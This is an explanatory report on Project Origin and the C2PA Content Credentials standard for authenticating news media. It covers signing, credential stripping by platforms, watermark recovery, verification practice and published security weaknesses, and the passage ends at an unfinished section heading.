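# Project Origin's provenance approach and its limits against AI-generated media

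## How Project Origin proposed to authenticate news

Project Origin was an alliance of the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and The New York Times. It developed a way for news publishers to sign their reports cryptographically, so that a viewer who finds a video on another website can check which organisation published it and whether anyone has altered it since. A media file's provenance is its recorded history, including who made or published it, with what tools, and how it changed. The alliance's ideas went into a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and signed records that follow this standard are publicly called Content Credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, has since taken over the alliance's work.

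### Fakes that borrow a broadcaster's name

Broadcasters once controlled the channels that carried their programmes from the studio to the home. Microsoft's *Project Origin*, a plain-language account of the scheme, contrasts this with the web, where other sites and millions of users repost a video before it reaches a given screen, and any of them can alter it. The founders worried most about what they called brand hijacking, in which a forger puts a well-known logo or studio set on an invented report to exploit the audience's trust in the broadcaster. Deepfakes increased the risk because a forger could now synthesise the presenter too.

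*Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing* (Aythora, Burke‐Agüero et al., 2020) considers three responses to synthetic media. Publishers could teach audiences to be more sceptical, which Project Origin's founders thought effective but at odds with decades of work to make people trust news brands. They could also use detectors, software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made or altered it, or attach provenance information to their content.

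The founders expected detectors to help only for a while, because forgers could use a good detector to train better fakes. In a generative adversarial network, one program makes fakes, another tries to tell them from real material, and the first improves by learning what gets past the second. A forger can use any available detector as the second program. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Microsoft, called detection "destined to fail". *Fighting Misinformation with Authenticated C2PA Provenance Metadata* (Earnshaw, Dupras and MacCormack, 2023) predicted that detectors in general use would stay useful for a matter of weeks. These were forecasts from people who were building the alternative, and they don't show how accurate detectors have proved.

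Project Origin proposed marking genuine news reports instead of fake ones. A forged BBC bulletin may contain no flaw that a person or program can find, but the forger cannot put the BBC's signature on it. The scheme requires cooperation only from publishers, who want their reports to be recognized.

The scheme needs viewers to look for the signature, and at the start almost no publisher would be signing. Aythora and colleagues therefore wanted video players to show a neutral signal for unsigned material, so that nobody would read a missing signature as a warning. This was fair to publishers who had not yet joined, but it meant that players would show the same signal for an unsigned forgery as for a real bulletin from a broadcaster that does not sign. The founders did not plan to detect deepfakes in general or police copyright, and they expected the scheme to be one part of an answer to disinformation.

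### From AMP to a common standard

Microsoft began its part of the work in early 2019. According to Microsoft's later account, Eric Horvitz of its research arm showed deepfakes of political leaders to the director of a major news organisation, who asked him what could be done. Horvitz gathered a team, which built a prototype called AMP (Authentication of Media via Provenance).

A publisher using AMP creates a manifest, a signed data file that contains a hash of the video (a short number computed from its contents) and some details about the video. The manifest goes into a database, where a browser can look it up even if the video arrives without it. AMP also registers the manifest on a ledger, a shared log that a consortium of media companies would govern and that no member could alter undetected. The viewer's browser fetches the manifest, recomputes the video's hash, checks it against the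 manifest and displays the result. England and colleagues initially kept manifests separate from the videos because existing formats and browsers didn't support embedding them, but they hoped to embed them later.

Accounts of the alliance give three different years for its start, and each refers to something that happened:

- **2018** is the year that the founders' own paper gives for the News Provenance Project of The New York Times, one of the three separate efforts that later merged. The others were AMP and a joint project of the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada.
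- **2019** is when the groups found one another, notably at a meeting in London that May under the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit forum. Earnshaw and colleagues date Project Origin from this year, as do Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, in *Media Provenance*.
- **2020** is when the four organisations set up Origin as a formal project, in Microsoft's telling.

On 22 February 2021, Microsoft and the BBC joined Adobe, Arm, Intel and the image-verification company Truepic in founding C2PA. C2PA combined Origin's requirements with those of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that had worked on the same problem for artists and photographers. It published version 1.0 of its standard in January 2022. The standard kept AMP's manifests, hashes and certificates, and it normally places the manifest inside the media file. It does not use AMP's ledger, and IPTC (2026) tells publishers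 in its FAQ that they need no blockchain.

IPTC joined Origin's steering committee in March 2023. Microsoft, the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were already members, and The New York Times took part through its research department (IPTC, 2023). IPTC says it "adopted" the project in 2024, and IPTC's Media Provenance Committee now continues the work.

### Signing a video, step by step

Suppose a broadcaster has saved a finished report on a flood as an MP4 file. Its signing software first records a set of statements, which the standard calls assertions. These might give the date and place of filming, a caption, a thumbnail image and any staff edits. C2PA (2025) requires two assertions in every manifest. One lists actions, such as "created", "edited" or "published", and the other, the hard binding, ties the manifest to this file.

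The hard binding is a hash. The software runs the bytes of the video through a public function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 256-bit number. The same bytes always give the same number, any change to them gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. For an MP4 file, the calculation skips certain sections that may safely change in transit. It also includes the positions of the sections, so that a forger cannot rearrange the file unnoticed.

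Next the software compiles the claim, a list containing a hash of every assertion, and signs it with a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A company called a certificate authority issues and signs a certificate that links the public key to a named holder. Secure websites use the same arrangement. A time-stamping service can add its own signature to prove when the manifest existed, which keeps the manifest valid after the certificate expires. Finally the software puts the manifest into the MP4 file.

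The viewer's browser or app contains a validator, software that reads the manifest and checks it. Earnshaw and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The validator finds the manifest in the file.
2. It checks the signature on the claim, and follows the certificate up to an authority on its trust list, the list of certificates that it accepts as belonging to recognised signers.
3. It computes the hash of the video afresh and compares the result with the hash in the hard binding.
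4. It compares each assertion with the hash of that assertion in the claim.

If every check passes, the viewer can take the assertions as the signer's own statements about this video.

To let a player start checking a streamed video before downloading all of it, the software divides the video into chunks and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, the root of a Merkle tree. Only the root goes into the hard binding. In a video of eight chunks, a player that has received chunk 3 computes its hash, combines it with the hash of chunk 4, combines the result with the joint hash of chunks 1 and 2, then with that of chunks 5 to 8, and compares the outcome with the root. The player needs three extra hashes for this check, and would need ten for a video of 1,024 chunks.

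If someone changes one byte of the picture in the MP4 file, the signature still passes because the broadcaster's claim is unchanged, and the assertions still match the claim. Step 3 fails because the fresh hash differs from the recorded one. A forger could overwrite the recorded hash with the new value, but the hard binding is itself an assertion, so it would no longer match the claim and step 4 would fail. Rewriting the claim to match would break the signature in step 2. To repair that, the forger would need the broadcaster's private key, since any other key leads to a different certificate.

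Innocent changes also break the binding. In *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata*, Simmons and Winograd (2024) note that users often make harmless edits to a clip before they post it, and that changing a single bit is enough to break the binding. They fear that viewers who see an alert each time will stop heeding alerts. Often no alert appears at all, because many platforms and tools remove, or "strip", the manifest when they process a file.

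### How a publisher's name gets into the manifest

Under the early standard, the broadcaster signed the manifest with its own certificate. In *Fighting misinformation*, a guide to the draft, the BBC architect Halford treated the signer's identity as the main basis on which viewers would decide whether to trust the assertions. C2PA removed organisational identity from the core standard in version 2.0, published in January 2024. Signing certificates now go to products, such as cameras and editing programs, that pass a review under C2PA's conformance programme. The signature therefore identifies the tool, and other customers of the same product, honest or not, can get a valid signature from it too.

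An identity assertion restores the publisher's name to the manifest. It is a separately signed statement that names the person or organisation behind the content. The Creator Assertions Working Group, a body outside C2PA, defines the mechanism in its *Identity Assertion* specification. In the flood example, the broadcaster uses its own certificate to sign a list of the manifest's assertions, and the signed list becomes another assertion. The tool then signs the claim, which covers the identity assertion along with the rest. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* now directs organisations to this method. IPTC reported that, at a summit in Toronto in April 2026, one speaker compared the tool's record to the nutrition label on a soup can and the identity assertion to the brand on the front. Bruce MacCormack, who chairs IPTC's provenance committee, told the same audience that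 "C2PA alone is insufficient".

C2PA's trust list covers the signing tools, and the second certificate needs a separate list. For news organisations, validators that follow the identity specification must support IPTC's Verified News Publishers List. A publisher applies by completing a questionnaire about its company and its news output. If IPTC approves the application, a commercial certificate authority issues the certificate, which costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a year. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* names the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcaster WDR and the news agency AFP among those involved. IPTC checks that an applicant is who it claims to be and that it publishes journalism, but not whether the journalism is accurate or good.

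Few tools support the full arrangement. In July 2026, IPTC knew of only one commercial signing product, from the company Trufo, that had the recommended kind of identity assertions built in. Readers may well find news pictures whose valid credentials identify the software but not the newsroom.

### What a valid credential shows

When both signatures pass, the viewer knows who signed the file and that its protected content has not changed since, but the content may still be false. C2PA also does not judge whether the provenance data is true. A signer can enter the wrong date, by mistake or on purpose, and the manifest will still be valid. A broadcaster that falls for a staged video and signs it in good faith will produce a valid credential. The credential on an honest video also stays valid if someone reposts the file unaltered under a caption placing the flood in another country, because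 the caption is not part of the file. The date and place in the manifest could expose the false caption, but only if the broadcaster recorded them and the viewer opens the manifest.

BBC Verify, the BBC's verification team, examines pictures and video that members of the public send in. It compares locations and weather and searches for earlier copies online. In a trial that Bevan and colleagues describe, the BBC wrote the results of these checks into the manifest and signed them together with the picture. The signature proves that the BBC made those statements about that picture, but not that the checks were sound, so a viewer who distrusts the BBC gains little. Aythora and colleagues had similarly described editorial trustworthiness as an input that the system can protect and carry along but cannot create.

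A missing credential does not show whether a file is genuine, because most publishers and nearly all eyewitnesses do not sign their media, and files lose their manifests in transit. Project Origin's founders wanted a neutral signal for unsigned media. IPTC, one of the project's successors, now hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. That inference would hold only if almost all genuine news carried credentials and kept them until it reached the viewer's screen. Until then, it would count against small newsrooms and eyewitnesses with phones, although the founders insisted that their system must not silence voices or become a barrier to entry for any news organisation.

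### Signing news and labelling AI output

Content Credentials are also used to identify AI-generated media. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach them to images and other media that their AI systems generate, with a field in the manifest that marks the content as synthetic. TikTok reads this field when a user uploads a file and adds its own label. Both uses rely on the same format and cryptography, which is partly why people debating credentials tend to treat news authentication and AI labeling as one.

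A publisher wants its credential to stay attached, and anyone who strips it from a genuine report only leaves the report unsigned. But someone who wants to pass off a synthetic picture as a photograph has good reason to remove its AI label, because the picture then looks like any other unsigned file. They don't need to remove anything if the generator never added a label.

An AI label needs only the signature of the tool that made the picture, while a news report also needs an identity assertion. A validator accepts a correctly signed AI image as readily as a correctly signed BBC report, so a "valid" result does not show that the content is real. A platform can also handle one use well and neglect the other. For example, automatically labelling synthetic uploads does not help a viewer find out whether a clip came from the BBC.

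## Keeping credentials attached on the way to the audience

A signed file passes through several programs between the newsroom and a viewer's phone, and any of them can drop the manifest without changing how the picture looks. C2PA chose to allow this, and IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design". Many tools and platforms have legitimate reasons to delete metadata, such as privacy, and requiring them to keep it could break compatibility and take control away from users. Such a requirement would also be hard to enforce, since anyone can copy just the picture into a new file.

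### From the newsroom to the website

Files start losing their credentials before publication. In April 2026, CBC/Radio-Canada and the industry group Media Cluster Norway presented a map of newsroom workflows drawn up with more than 20 media organisations. According to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026), the map shows that older tools strip metadata when they import a file and that transcoding, the conversion of a video to another format or quality, breaks the hash. Most newsrooms cannot yet keep an unbroken chain from camera to viewer. Adobe Premiere can keep a manifest through editing, but the specialised programs many newsrooms use to edit video cannot, as 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reported from a summit in Tokyo.

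The group advises adding the organisation's signature at publication, because later steps would invalidate a signature added when the material arrives. IPTC goes further and tells publishers to delete every earlier manifest and sign a new one that contains only what they are willing to vouch for, since few tools can yet redact sensitive details selectively. The viewer then loses the camera's record and has to rely on the newsroom's.

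Processing continues after a photograph is signed at publication. A content management system turns one photograph of the flood into several sizes for different screens. Each size is a new file with different bytes, so each needs its own manifest. The pictures then go to a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that hold copies close to readers. The CDN may shrink or recompress them again. IPTC's *How can a media organisation implement Media Provenance and C2PA?* says that any step that modifies the media has to sign it again. The BBC avoided the problem in its first trial by serving a handful of signed files unmodified. CBC added an instruction to its image addresses telling the CDN not to resize the images.

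Most CDNs also have a setting that preserves metadata. Using this setting alone can be worse than losing the manifest, because if the CDN still recompresses the picture, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. A validator will then report the picture as changed since signing, just as it would a forgery, whereas without the manifest the picture would only look unsigned.

Video adds the problem of streaming, in which a service cuts a programme into short segments at several quality levels and the viewer's player switches between those levels. The technology director of France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, writes in *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA* (Rat, 2025) that signing was easier than distribution and playback. Some suppliers that advertised their part in the C2PA consortium were not ready. The broadcaster therefore began with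 progressive download, in which the player fetches one ordinary video file. C2PA has since published a method for live streams, but in July 2026 IPTC knew of no production service that used it.

### From the website to a social platform

Social platforms deleted metadata long before Content Credentials existed. A 2013 IPTC survey found that Facebook, Twitter and Flickr removed details such as the copyright owner's name from photographs, according to infoDOCKET's *Facebook, Twitter Called Out for Deleting Photo Metadata* (2013). In *C2PA Investigations* (2025), the software developer Tim Bray attributes the scarcity of credentials online to the deletion of metadata by social platforms and professional publishing software. He thinks publishers probably want their credentials kept, but considers deletion a defensible default on social media.

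A screenshot removes the manifest without the platform doing anything. The phone saves the screen as a new picture and copies none of the original file's metadata. Someone who screenshots the broadcaster's flood photograph and posts it is sharing an unsigned file, usually without knowing that the original had a credential.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post tested how eight large platforms handle credentials on AI-generated media. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained a Content Credential naming OpenAI, and posted it in October 2025 using each platform's default settings. All eight platforms removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was "altered or synthetic", in a description viewers had to click to open. A test with one clip can't show how often each platform removes credentials, but the consistent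 result suggests that removal was normal practice.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them as AI, about a third. TikTok labelled only the output of its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

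In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, partly because Google's generators were adding credentials more consistently. IPTC (2026) then worked out from the results which kinds of metadata each platform was reading. Meta's generator marks its images with an older IPTC metadata field instead of a Content Credential, while Google and OpenAI use credentials built to different versions of the C2PA standard.

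| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | Pattern in the results |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Labelled everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Labelled OpenAI and Meta content, missed Google's more complex credentials |
| YouTube | about 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI, missed Meta's images |
| TikTok | about a third | Missed Meta's images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Appears to read the older field and ignore credentials |

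LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score because each missed one company's output. These failures stem more from poor coordination than from flawed cryptography, and Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to fix them "tomorrow" if they choose to.

All three tests measured how platforms treated AI output, and none included a signed news report. The Washington Post's finding probably applies to news too, because a platform that discards metadata when it processes an upload has no reason to keep the BBC's manifest while deleting OpenAI's. The labelling rates are much weaker evidence about news. A platform can read the "made with AI" field at upload, add its own label and discard the manifest, so it could label every AI item and still strip every credential. Instagram apparently did not use Content Credentials for the few labels it applied. To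 help a news publisher, a platform would have to read the identity assertion, check it against the list of verified publishers and show the publisher's name.

LinkedIn comes closest to carrying credentials through to the audience. It puts a small "cr" pin on images with valid credentials, and clicking it shows the signing tool and the owner of the signing certificate. Since that certificate normally belongs to a product, the details may identify the software that signed the flood photograph but not the broadcaster. IPTC also found that the image LinkedIn displays no longer contains the manifest, so a reader who downloads it can't repeat the check and has to trust LinkedIn's.

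### How many publishers sign

IPTC's Metawatch project measures how much image metadata survives on publishers' own websites. Each month its crawler downloads the lead images of up to 20 recent articles from each site on a list of news publishers and checks them for metadata. In July 2026 it found manifests on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). OpenAI had signed six of the manifests, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design program Canva two. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. The most common credential therefore marked a picture as AI-generated, and no news organisation had signed any of the manifests.

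That absence is weaker evidence than it looks. Metawatch records whose certificate signed the manifest but does not yet read identity assertions, so a newspaper that signed through Adobe's software would be listed as Adobe. The crawler also ignores video.

IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that by 1 November the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 publishers, or about 40 images. Some of the increase may come from newsrooms that sign their images, and some from newsrooms that illustrate articles with AI images. Even if the whole increase were signed journalism, more than 99% of lead images would still reach readers without a credential.

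Stripping may cause much of the gap, because ordinary metadata is scarce too. In September 2026, 89.3% of the sampled images had no embedded metadata, not even a photographer's name. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) warns that a crawler at the end of the process can't distinguish a file that lost its metadata from one that never had any. Publishers can fix their systems. None of USA Today's images carried credit information in a comparable 2019 survey, but 95% of those sampled in September 2026 did. Over the first four monthly crawls, however, 18 publishers went from some metadata to none, and only nine went from none to some.

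A few broadcasters do sign their programmes routinely. France Télévisions signs its main 13:00 and 20:00 news programmes every day. After editorial approval, its system adds details such as the journalists' names and the sources of the footage, then signs the file with the broadcaster's certificate. The video player on its news site checks the signature and displays the result. According to Jouinot (2025), in *France Télévisions adopts the C2PA standard to authenticate its content*, the signed programmes appear on a dedicated page of that site. Viewers there already know whose programme they are watching, and the page does little for copies that appear elsewhere, which were what Project Origin's founders worried about.

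Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, launched a test version in 2026 that covers photographs on its website, with audio and video to follow. Readers can click a "cr" mark to see where a photograph came from. In Tokyo that October, a Japanese broadcaster disclosed that it had been using C2PA in production for a year, IPTC (2026) reported.

Other projects have kept credentials attached under controlled conditions. CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union have shot a video on a Sony camera that signs its footage, edited it in Adobe Premiere, and sent it through a purpose-built publishing tool to a player that displayed its credentials. Sony and Reuters demonstrated in September 2026 that provenance data could survive near-live file transfer and production.

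### Who pays and who benefits

IPTC expects a newsroom to spend less on its certificate than on connecting the signing software to its production systems. France Télévisions spent six months on trials with Dalet, its news production software supplier, before it began daily signing. Bevan and colleagues describe how engineers in the BBC Verify trial built a plug-in for the system journalists already used to record their checks, so that signing would add almost no work for them. This approach shifts the work to engineers, whom small newsrooms may not have.

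BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two signing cameras for Suspilne and for the services that transfer and process the pictures, while SSL.com donated the certificates. Norway has tried to spread the cost across its industry. Project Reynir, which Media Cluster Norway runs, aimed to bring C2PA to 80% of Norwegian newsrooms by the end of 2026, partly by giving some 200 local newspapers access to shared technology so that each doesn't have to build its own.

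Signing also needs upkeep. A speaker at IPTC's Toronto summit warned that current validators can't read the output of some tools built for early versions of the standard. IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* includes a CBC story whose older certificate no longer validates. An archive of signed news can thus lose its value as evidence even if nobody changes the files.

The publisher bears these costs, but much of the benefit depends on platforms it does not control. IPTC tells platforms that credentials would let them label AI content automatically, give users a reason to trust what they see there, and help moderators separate known publishers from unknown sources. A platform can use credentials for labelling and moderation by reading the manifest privately. To give users a reason for trust, it has to design a way to display the manifest, explain it to them and deal with credentials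 that break for innocent reasons. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes.

The Washington Post found that Microsoft's LinkedIn and platforms owned by Google and Meta were removing credentials, even though all three companies sat on C2PA's steering committee. Google said that adoption would take time. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, concluded from Indicator's first audit that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". The evidence is consistent with his conclusion, but it can't show whether the cause was reluctance or slow engineering. The improvement by March suggests that at least some of the problem was fixable.

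### Recovering a lost manifest

The standard's remedy for stripping is the soft binding, a way to find a manifest again after the file has lost it. One kind uses a watermark, a signal hidden in the picture or sound. Before publishing the flood photograph, the broadcaster's software encodes an identifier in small changes to the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest under that identifier in an online registry. If a platform later strips the manifest, the watermark stays in the picture. A validator that recognises the watermark reads the identifier and uses it to retrieve the manifest from the registry.

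The other kind uses a fingerprint, which does not alter the picture. Software computes an identifier from the content, giving similar pictures similar identifiers, then searches a database for a close match. The hash in the hard binding cannot be used for this because it matches only identical bytes. According to IPTC, soft bindings can survive cropping, colour changes, rotation and screenshots. The Content Authenticity Initiative calls a manifest with this kind of backup a "Durable Content Credential".

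A recovered manifest offers less assurance than one that stayed attached to its file, because the platform's recompressed copy no longer matches the hard binding. The viewer learns which original the copy probably came from, but not whether somebody altered it. A watermark that survives cropping will still point to the original after someone crops the rescue boats out of a flood photo. IPTC recommends storing a thumbnail of the original in the registry to confirm that the watermark belongs to the right file, and a viewer could compare the thumbnail with the copy by eye.

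Matching also produces errors, because it relies on statistics. A validator may miss a watermark, which leaves the photograph unsigned. It may also report a watermark that is not there, and a stranger's picture may then appear under the broadcaster's name, which is the harm that Project Origin set out to prevent.

Anyone who knows exactly how a watermark works can learn to remove it, so most vendors keep their methods secret, and IPTC believes an open standard for a tamper-resistant watermark is impossible. Adobe has published the details of its TrustMark system, which IPTC considers suitable only against accidental removal. That may be enough for news in many cases, since platforms that remove a watermark by recompressing an upload do so by accident. Weak protection against deliberate removal matters more for AI labels, which people remove on purpose.

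Private watermarking systems make checking more work. The file doesn't indicate which watermarking service the publisher used, so C2PA requires a validator to query every service on its approved list. A proposed shortcut called signposting adds a second, open watermark that only identifies the right service. C2PA's guidance describes signposting, but the standard does not yet include it. Registries also need funding, and IPTC says they can be expensive to maintain. If a registry closes, the publishers that used it lose the link from their files to their manifests.

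AI companies can use watermarks more simply than news publishers can. Since May 2026, OpenAI has added Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside Content Credentials, because uploads, resizing and screenshots can destroy the metadata (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). The watermark only has to indicate that an image came from OpenAI's tools, which a detector can report without retrieving a manifest. A news photograph's watermark has to lead to a stored record of the publisher's name, the date and the place, and the viewer's app has to look for that record.

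## Checking an item: credentials, watermarks and detectors

When a newsroom's verification desk receives a video of a flood from a social platform, it has to find out where the file came from and whether it shows what the caption claims. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) calls the first task authentication and the second verification in its *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026). Neither task can replace the other. CITP advises newsrooms to combine several tools at different stages and not to expect a verdict of "real" or "fake" from any of them.

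### The order of checks

The desk should start with the manifest, because a signature either passes or fails, while watermark readers and detectors work with probabilities. It should also look for the earliest copy of the video, since reposts often lose the manifest. It should then check for a watermark and, after that, run a detector. Throughout, the desk should continue its ordinary reporting by contacting the person who posted the clip, comparing landmarks and weather, and searching for older versions.

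| Result | What the desk can conclude | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Valid manifest with a recognised publisher's identity assertion | The publisher signed this file, and the protected content has not changed since | Whether the report is true and the caption fits it |
| Valid manifest naming only a camera or program | That product signed the file | Who used it, and on what material |
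| Valid manifest recording AI use | An AI tool made or edited the content | How much the tool changed |
| Signer unknown, or certificate revoked | The manifest's statements have no reliable author | Where the file came from |
| Manifest present, but the hash doesn't match | The file has changed since signing | Whether a forger or a platform's software changed it |
| Watermark leading to a stored manifest | The file probably derives from the stored original | Whether the hashes match and, if not, what differs |
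| Watermark from an AI tool | The tool probably made or edited the content | How much it changed, and whether the watermark is an error or a forgery |
| Detector alarm | The clip deserves a closer look | Nearly everything |
| No credential, watermark or alarm | Very little | Everything |

The case in the last row will be the most common for some time, because few news images carry credentials. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) describes how Google's messaging app now displays the recorded history of a photo, video or audio clip on Android phones. A file without credentials has no history to display, and the app doesn't judge whether anything is real. If an unsigned clip has a broadcaster's logo, the desk can look for a signed original on the broadcaster's site and compare the two.

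### Which results deserve high confidence

In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when a validator combines all three kinds of evidence. One of them, Eric Horvitz, started Microsoft's part of Project Origin. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service signs the file, adds a watermark, computes a fingerprint, and stores records that link all three. They listed 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce and rated each one, giving 20 a rating of high confidence.

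In 16 of the 20 combinations, the manifest attached to the file passes every check. This one situation accounts for so many because the rating is then the same whatever the watermark and fingerprint checks return.

In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. This can happen when a platform deletes the metadata but leaves the picture data unchanged, or when somebody replaces the original manifest with another. If the platform has also recompressed the picture, confidence drops to low.

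A fingerprint never gives high confidence without one of these matches. Two different pictures can share a fingerprint, and an edit too small to change the fingerprint can still change what a picture means. Young and colleagues want a person to review fingerprint matches.

The figure of 20 in 60 refers to kinds of result, so it does not mean that a third of files will pass. A high-confidence result, like any valid credential, does not show that the signer's statements are true. The ratings reflect how a company that co-founded C2PA thinks a well-run system should behave. Other researchers have found that real validators behave less well.

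Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and that companies give forensic investigators access to the lower-confidence ones. A verification desk belongs in the same group as the investigators because its staff can weigh a possible fingerprint match against other evidence.

Their procedure stops as soon as an attached manifest passes. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, give a reason to keep checking. They produced images whose valid manifests didn't mention AI but whose pixels contained a watermark identifying the images as AI-generated. Each check passed when run separately. C2PA guidance requires a manifest to state how new content originated, but a validator cannot determine whether the signer did so truthfully. Nemecek and colleagues classified all 3,500 of their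 test images correctly by comparing the two results. They could read the watermarks because they had added them, whereas a newsroom may not have the tool for reading a company's private watermark. A newsroom that does have it should check for the watermark even when a file's manifest is valid.

### Reversal attacks

A reversal attack makes authentic media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear authentic. Young and colleagues give an example in which every statement in the manifest is true. Someone takes a real photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as erasing a small object in the background. The tool signs the result and records in the manifest that AI modified part of the picture. A platform reads the manifest and displays a label such as "AI-generated or modified". People who want to dismiss the photograph as fake can then cite the label as evidence.

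The remedy is to show more of the manifest. If the validator displays a thumbnail of the original and marks the changed region, a viewer can see that the flood was there before the edit. Viewers can't see this from a one-line label, or on a platform that reads the manifest at upload and then discards it. Young and colleagues therefore ask platforms to let users download the full manifest.

Someone can also discredit a real photograph without editing it. They use an AI generator to make a similar picture from it, then publish a detector's correct finding that the new picture is synthetic as evidence that the original is fake. A signature on the original is the best defence, because it lets the photographer or publisher show which file they vouched for.

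An attacker might sign an AI image with a stolen certificate and claim that a camera captured it. Young and colleagues expect a good validator to catch this if someone has reported the theft and the validator's trust list is up to date. Many validators' trust lists are out of date.

### Flaws in the standard and its validators

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (April 2026), is a security analysis of C2PA. Most of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. They object to how C2PA uses cryptography, though they found no fault with the underlying cryptography itself. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

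The most serious problem Golaszewski and colleagues found concerns revocation. When an attacker obtains a signing key or misuses the device that holds it, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate so that validators that check its status stop accepting it. C2PA makes this check optional to protect privacy, because asking the authority about one certificate may reveal what the validator's user is looking at. The standard forbids downloading a complete list of revoked certificates instead, although Golaszewski and colleagues consider that better for privacy.

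On 27 August 2025, Nikon announced a C2PA signing service for its Z6 III camera, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw that let the camera sign a picture it had not taken, and he later obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, in a notice that Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced the next day. Nikon stopped issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service.

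Sources differ on when Nikon revoked the certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, published on 22 September 2025, says Nikon had just emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate issued before the suspension. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November. September fits the evidence better. PetaPixel reported that Horshack's images already failed when he forced a validator to check for revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues also describe a test "over six months" after the revocation, but their document is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November.

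Revocation had little effect on what users saw because the available validators did not check for it by default. In the later test, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

The team reports three further weaknesses:

- **Timestamps:** Nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted timestamp, so someone can replace it undetected. The validator then displays the wrong signing date.
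- **Unprotected parts of files:** The hard binding skips some sections so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts the location in such a section. The team changed the location in one photograph, and the validator ProofMode Verify displayed the false place without a warning.
- **Disagreement between validators:** Tools that had passed C2PA's conformance programme gave opposite answers about the same file, in some cases about whether AI had made it. The programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine source code.

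Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA achieves none of its security goals. In a milder notice about the research, UMBC said that C2PA makes changes to provenance statements detectable but that this is insufficient. UMBC's version describes the ordinary case better, because altering the protected picture still breaks the binding as long as the broadcaster's key and signing tool are secure. The findings mainly undermine confidence in the signer after a security failure, and in dates and places even without one.

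C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 of the standard in February, before the analysis appeared, and said that it improved validation and tamper detection. Young and colleagues describe one change, which lets certificates reflect how secure the signing device or service is. A validator could then treat a signature from a well-protected server differently from one made on a home computer. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, published in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

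In July, IPTC addressed whether C2PA metadata can be hacked. It said the standard uses the same kind of cryptography as internet banking and that recent versions had fixed early problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. But requiring a timestamp doesn't prevent someone from replacing it, and IPTC did not discuss revocation. The new security levels have limits too. In August, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* with a valid credential from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security level C2PA currently defines.

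A desk can compensate for some of this by running a file through more than one validator, switching on revocation checking where the software allows it, and searching for reported flaws in the camera or program that signed the file. It should confirm the date and place from other evidence, even when the manifest is valid.

### How much a detector's alarm is worth

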